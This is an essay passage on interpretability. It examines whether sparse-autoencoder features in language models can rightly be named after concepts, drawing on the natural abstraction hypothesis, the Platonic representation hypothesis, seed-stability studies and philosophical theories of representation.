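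Arguments about whether models contain natural concepts often conflate three claims: that models share concepts with each other, that they share them with people, and that single features represent them. Any of these can be true without the others. Two models might both make a distinction that no person has noticed. A model might also have the ordinary concept of a dog but spread it over a hundred features, none of which should be named "dog". Naming a feature after a concept is only right if that single feature represents the concept, but most of the theory is about whether concepts are shared.

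### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the best-known case for natural concepts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but you only need the gear's rotation angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems have small summaries like this, which contain all the information about the system that is relevant far away. Under this hypothesis, people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and a wide variety of minds and machines should learn roughly the same ones.

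*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) supports the claim about people with an argument from language. There are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into dogs and everything else, so labeled examples alone could never identify the right one. Yet people learn what "dog" means from a handful of examples. They must therefore have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word, and different people's lists must largely agree, even though they have seen different dogs. The argument is strong for people, but it extends to language models only if they learn the same patterns.

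Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical definition. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as the two halves of a passage, and let $\Lambda$ be a candidate summary. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

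Mediation means that once you know the summary, one half gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either half is enough to determine the summary with no uncertainty ($H$).

Suppose a collection contains only recipes and court rulings, all in English, and the two halves of a text have nothing in common beyond its type. The conditions then rule out summaries that are too broad or too specific:

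| Candidate summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The text is in English | fails, because "flour" in one half makes "oven" likelier in the other | holds |
| The text is a recipe or a ruling | holds | holds |
| The type of text and its first word | holds | fails, because the second half doesn't reveal the first word |

Wentworth and Lorell consider two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but use different summaries, both of which satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can be sure of computing her summary from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The guarantee requires a natural summary because Bob could use $X_1$ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice must then be able to compute her summary from $X_1$ and, by the same argument, from $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition. If both summaries are natural,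 each can be computed from the other, so they contain the same information.

Natural latents are the best reason to think a feature could have a right name, because a name for a natural latent would describe something that any equally accurate model of the same text must also contain in some form.

Natural latents don't always exist. Three flips of a biased coin have none, because although the flips are independent given the coin's bias, nobody can work out the bias from one flip. With 1,000 flips split into two halves, the bias is approximately a natural latent, because either half gives a good estimate of it. Words are often like single flips, in that a reader can rarely tell what a passage is about from one word but usually can from a hundred.

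A researcher who accepted the hypothesis would therefore choose a feature's level by asking what separate stretches of text have in common. The Cross-Chunk SAE comes close to this because it learns to predict one passage from its neighbor, though its training doesn't check mediation. Like averaging whole passages, choosing levels this way would favor topics and lose details the model needs to predict the next word.

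### What the theorems leave open

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) is the most detailed critique. One of its objections is that the definitions depend on how you divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always either both near 5 or both near −5. Each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's, so the sign is redundant. But you can also describe the pair by its center and the distance between the particles. If the distance varies independently of the center, these two numbers share no information, so the sign is no longer redundant.

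Wentworth replies that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into nearby patches. The critics answer that physicists often use centers of mass, which combine particles from many patches. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the parts. Text has several plausible divisions, including tokens, passages and conversation turns, and each could lead to different natural latents.

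How a passage is divided can determine whether a concept meets the redundancy condition. Suppose the first half of a passage contains "We'll take the bridge" and the second contains "We'll take the tunnel". A reader of the whole passage would recognize at once that the plan changed, but could not tell from either half alone. The concept of a change of plan therefore fails the redundancy condition, even though it is a good concept. A longer passage might mention the change several times, but the conditions give no reason to expect that.

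Chan and colleagues also point out that no theorem shows natural abstractions to be discrete. Any small piece of a gear is enough to work out the gear's speed and temperature, but also any mixture of the two, such as speed plus twice the temperature. Wentworth expects minds to use speed and temperature rather than the mixtures, but the mathematics only identifies the redundant information as a whole. It is therefore unclear whether people naming features are choosing between separate levels of abstraction or from a smooth range between words and ideas.

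The right summary may also depend on distance. A gear's speed matters to someone nearby but not to someone in another galaxy. In text, the exact word "wait" affects the next token, while the decision to abandon a plan may affect the next page. A model has to predict both, so it could need both levels of abstraction for the same passage. The early theorems were about infinite distances, which made them hard to apply here. The 2025 versions allow approximation, which brings them closer to realistic cases.

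Even a complete theory of this kind would describe information, not how a network stores it. A natural latent may be computable from a model's activations and still have no feature of its own. The theorem therefore supports the claim that models share natural latents, but not the use of conceptual names for single features.

Chan and colleagues complained that almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, there had been no major experiments. The most damaging result would be a capable model from which researchers could not recover a summary that clearly meets both conditions. This would not disprove the theorem, because its assumptions might not hold for that model, but the theorem would then be of little use for naming features.

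### Comparing how models arrange the same inputs

Other researchers have tested whether models share concepts by comparing which inputs they treat as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. They argue that images and text come from the same world, and that the more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations work for all of them. On this view, the best name for a feature is the one that also fits its counterparts in other capable models.

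Their main measure finds the $k$ nearest neighbors of each input in two models and counts how many are the same:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)$ is the set of neighbors of input $i$ in model $a$, and the final score is the average over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more benchmark tasks were more similar to one another. When Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models, better language models were more similar to the vision models.

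Some of the evidence depends on how researchers measured similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they learned. On several common measures, wider activation vectors score as more similar by chance. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare (144 for two 12-layer models, 1,600 for two 40-layer models), and researchers often report only the most similar pair.

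To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched and recalculated the similarity many times. They then counted only the part of the true score that exceeded a high threshold set from the shuffled scores. If the threshold is 0.30 and the true score is 0.37, the corrected score is $(0.37 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.30) = 0.10$. After correction, measures of overall arrangement showed little convergence. Models still agreed on which inputs were neighbors, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global agreement.

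Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned the agreement on neighbors. The original test used only 1,024 pictures with captions. In such a small set, two models may choose the same neighbor because nothing more similar is available. With more pictures, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to one about the same make of car. The researchers kept the same queries but searched larger collections:

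| Collection searched | Shared neighbors out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 1.35 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.08 |

The second figure is still far above chance, but very low for models that supposedly share a representation. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models also persisted when the number of neighbors was set to 1 percent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. This would also explain the earlier result, since ten neighbors out of 1,024 are already about 1 percent of the collection. Among recent language models, the more capable ones no longer agreed much more closely with vision models.

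The results favor naming features after broad concepts. "Cars" is more likely to describe something that vision and language models share than "cars seen from the front". But neighbor lists can't show which features the models have. Suppose two models each have one feature for boats and one for redness, in perpendicular directions. In the first model, the boat feature has a strength of 3 and the redness feature a strength of 1, and in the second these strengths are swapped. The nearest neighbor of a red boat is then a blue boat in the first model and a red car in the second, even though the same two feature names fit both models.

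*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that training determines the representations of certain prediction models only up to an invertible linear map, so this kind of stretching could realistically occur. Close agreement can be equally uninformative about features. For example, the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries for colored shapes describe the same activations, so all the neighbors are the same even though the named features differ.

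Comparing individual units would be more relevant. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. A similar test for language models could take a feature with a well-tested name, find the feature in another model that fires on the most similar texts, and test both on the same counterexamples. If the two features fired on the same original examples but differed on the counterexamples, they would need names at different levels of abstraction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives a reason to vary the texts, since measured similarity depends on the test data as well as the models.

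### Comparing features with human categories

Models could agree with one another and still divide the world differently from people. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with lists from classic psychology experiments. The lists sort words into categories such as birds and include people's ratings of how typical each member is. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

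Shani and colleagues had already found that language models' activations recover the categories fairly well but hardly reflect typicality. Bolik and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoder features would do better. They put each word in a sentence such as "This is a robin" and recorded which features were active on that word. They then measured how much the sets of active features overlapped between words, using the same formula that Karne used for translations.

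In the main experiment, on a small Gemma model, grouping words by their features matched the human categories less well than grouping them by the best ordinary embedding. For most categories, the correlation with typicality was close to zero. Similarity between feature sets followed similarity between the model's activations more closely than human judgments.

This counts against the idea that a dictionary simply exposes human concepts, but it is weaker evidence about individual features. The overlap measure counts every active feature equally. If "robin" activates one feature for birds and twenty for its spelling and grammar, the spelling and grammar features will dominate the comparison, even though "birds" could still be the right name for the first feature. Repeating the test without the features that have well-supported lexical names would show whether the rest are closer to human categories.

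A second experiment bears more directly on names. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing any. Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and counted the features on the noun that stopped firing:

$$R = \frac{\text{features active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel"}}{\text{features active for "shovel"}}$$

The researchers found a substantial mismatch between the change in active features and the change in meaning as people judge it, whereas $R$ would be zero if every feature represented a stable property of the object. Part of the mismatch could come from the dictionary, since a combined "yellow shovel" feature might replace the general one. Dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active can't pass this test, because each new active feature has to displace another. Whatever the cause, a feature named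 "shovels" that doesn't activate on yellow shovels needs a narrower name, or at least a warning about the exception.

### Whether a feature returns in another training run

If a feature corresponds to a real unit of the model, a second dictionary for the same model should contain it too. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their features. Dictionaries that keep only the strongest features were less stable across seeds than ones trained with a penalty on total strength. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

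Peng and colleagues' figure of 87 percent for two dictionaries of 4,096 features does not necessarily contradict the other study's result, because the two studies used different kinds of model and dictionaries of very different sizes. The rarer features that only large dictionaries contain could be less stable even if they are just as real.

Instability between training runs is compatible with a fixed list of true features. Suppose the list is longer than the dictionary and each run finds a random selection from it. If two selections of 131,000 features share 30 percent, the full list has about $131{,}000 / 0.30 \approx 437{,}000$ features. Nine runs would cover most of the list, so only about 4 percent ($0.7^9$) of the features found in the tenth would be new. If each run instead produces its own combinations, new features should keep appearing at a much higher rate. Some real features are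 easier to find than others, so the decline would be slower than in this calculation, but training ten dictionaries and counting the new features would still help distinguish the two explanations.

A researcher can apply the same idea to a single name by looking for a matching feature in a second dictionary. If a feature there passes the same tests with inserted words and paraphrases, the name probably doesn't depend on one set of starting weights. If the closest match fires only on the word "wait", while the original also fires on paraphrases, the name's level of abstraction depends on the dictionary. Finding no match is harder to interpret, because the second dictionary may have missed a real feature.

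Different starting points also affect the models themselves. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that networks trained from different seeds have measurably different representations, and Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which small networks with the same design and training data order learned different representations. A feature name that still fits when a new dictionary is trained may therefore not fit when the model is retrained from a different starting point.

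### Concepts without a word

Giving a feature a lexical, syntactic or conceptual name assumes that people already have words for what it tracks. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim rejected this assumption in their 2025 paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people will need new words for some machine concepts. Like a feature's name, a good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

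This could explain some awkward names. The feature whose name joined spatial barriers, enthusiasts and a television character may just respond to words beginning with "buff", or it might track something coherent that English has no short expression for. If so, a name at one of the usual levels would be either a long list or a concept that is nearly right.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes follow-up experiments in which researchers added a new word to a model's vocabulary and asked the model what it meant. They adjusted only the word's vector, until it captured what a set of example answers had in common. For one word, they used incorrect answers as the examples. When asked to describe these answers, Gemma mentioned "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" in one case and "truncated sentences, missing words" in another.

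These descriptions are at different levels of abstraction. A fluent, complete and badly mistaken answer fits the first but not the second. Inventing a word doesn't settle its level, because the examples that define it can have several things in common, just as a feature's activating examples can. A researcher could test which description is better by putting each into a prompt in place of the new word and comparing the answers.

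Researchers could apply the same method to a dictionary by training a new word on a feature's activating texts. The best candidates would be features for which judges easily spot the odd text out but every English name scores badly. A new word would be justified only if people who learn it from examples predict the feature's activity on unseen texts better than people who read the best English name. If people can't learn the word, the feature may represent something they can't grasp or nothing coherent, and this test alone wouldn't show which.

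### Flies, food or small dark moving things

Philosophers faced a similar naming problem long before language models existed. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In the wild, these are mostly flies, and flies are food. The signal in the frog's visual system that triggers the snap might therefore represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. If the frog snaps at an inedible pellet, it makes a mistake under the first two readings but not the third.

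If a horse in bad light triggers the same brain state as a dog, we need some reason to say that the state represents dogs and not "dogs, or horses in bad light". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) use it to criticize the Platonic hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Even if two models arrange their inputs identically, that doesn't show what any of their internal states represent. Similarly, a list of texts on which a feature fires doesn't show what the feature represents.

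Some answers appeal to function. Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the state. The frog's digestive system benefits only if the snap catches food, so on her view the signal represents food. Karen Neander looks at what the detector is supposed to respond to, so on her view the signal represents small, dark, moving things. In these accounts, evolution determines the function. Nicholas Shea argues that learning can do so too, and Landau and Keren think this makes the approach suitable for neural networks.

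Suppose a feature fires on every "wait" and raises the model's probability of a new plan coming next. Neander's approach favors the name "the word 'wait'". Millikan's favors "reconsidering a plan", because the later layers' prediction is right only when the writer is reconsidering. When the feature fires on "Please wait in the lobby", it is correct under the first name and mistaken under the second, so its firing there doesn't refute the second name. Researchers can't decide between the names using counterexamples alone, because they first have to agree on whether a feature can misrepresent its input.

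Function at least gives them something further to measure. A researcher could remove the feature and record how much worse the model predicts the following words:

$$\Delta = \text{loss without the feature} - \text{loss with the feature}$$

If $\Delta$ is clearly positive when the writer is reconsidering and negative in the hotel lobby, the feature helps in the first case and interferes in the second, as a fallible detector of reconsidering would. If it helps equally in both, the lexical name is better, and Millikan's approach no longer gives a reason to prefer the concept. A feature that helps in both cases but in different ways would need a name for each effect.

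This approach also explains why conceptual names are wrong for features in untrained networks. A feature that fires on "papers" in a network with random weights correlates perfectly with the word, but training never gave it a function. On a functional account, it doesn't represent written documents or anything else. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises the corresponding puzzle about people. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, but the copy has no history. Shea answers that the copy's states would acquire content as it began to learn.

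Landau and Keren recommend studying which parts of a network use a representation and for what, but they don't apply the theory to a particular feature. Researchers who trace circuits do something similar when they name a feature after its effect on the model's output. But they usually choose the name that best explains one answer, which is different from asking what function the feature served during training.

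### Choosing a level by its usefulness

The alternative is to stop looking for the right level. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that studied models trained on the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that each seemed valid but contradicted each other. If this can happen even with small, well-studied networks, it may be too much to expect a unique name for a feature in a large one. The features in a dictionary also depend on its size, training objective and random seed, which supports the same conclusion.

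That doesn't make every name equally good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow several standards from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity:

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$$

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. For names, the formula shows when an exception is worth adding. Suppose a feature named "words starting with S" stays silent on "short", and each version of the name predicts with 95 percent confidence. Adding "except 'short'" then improves the first term by about 4.2 bits for every occurrence of the word ($\log_2(0.95/0.05)$). Specifying one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the exception is worth adding if the data contain "short" at least four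 times.

So the better name depends on the texts. Including the exception is worthwhile in a collection about length and height, but the simpler name is better in one where "short" appears only twice. The same is true when changing the level of abstraction. "Reconsidering a plan" is harder to apply than the lexical name, so it is better only if it predicts enough cases where "wait" doesn't appear.

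This view would be hard to defend if researchers' purpose did not affect the level of abstraction they chose. Suppose researchers named the same features for monitoring, steering and tracing circuits, using several dictionaries and several models, and chose the same level each time. The simplest explanation would be that the level was already in the models.
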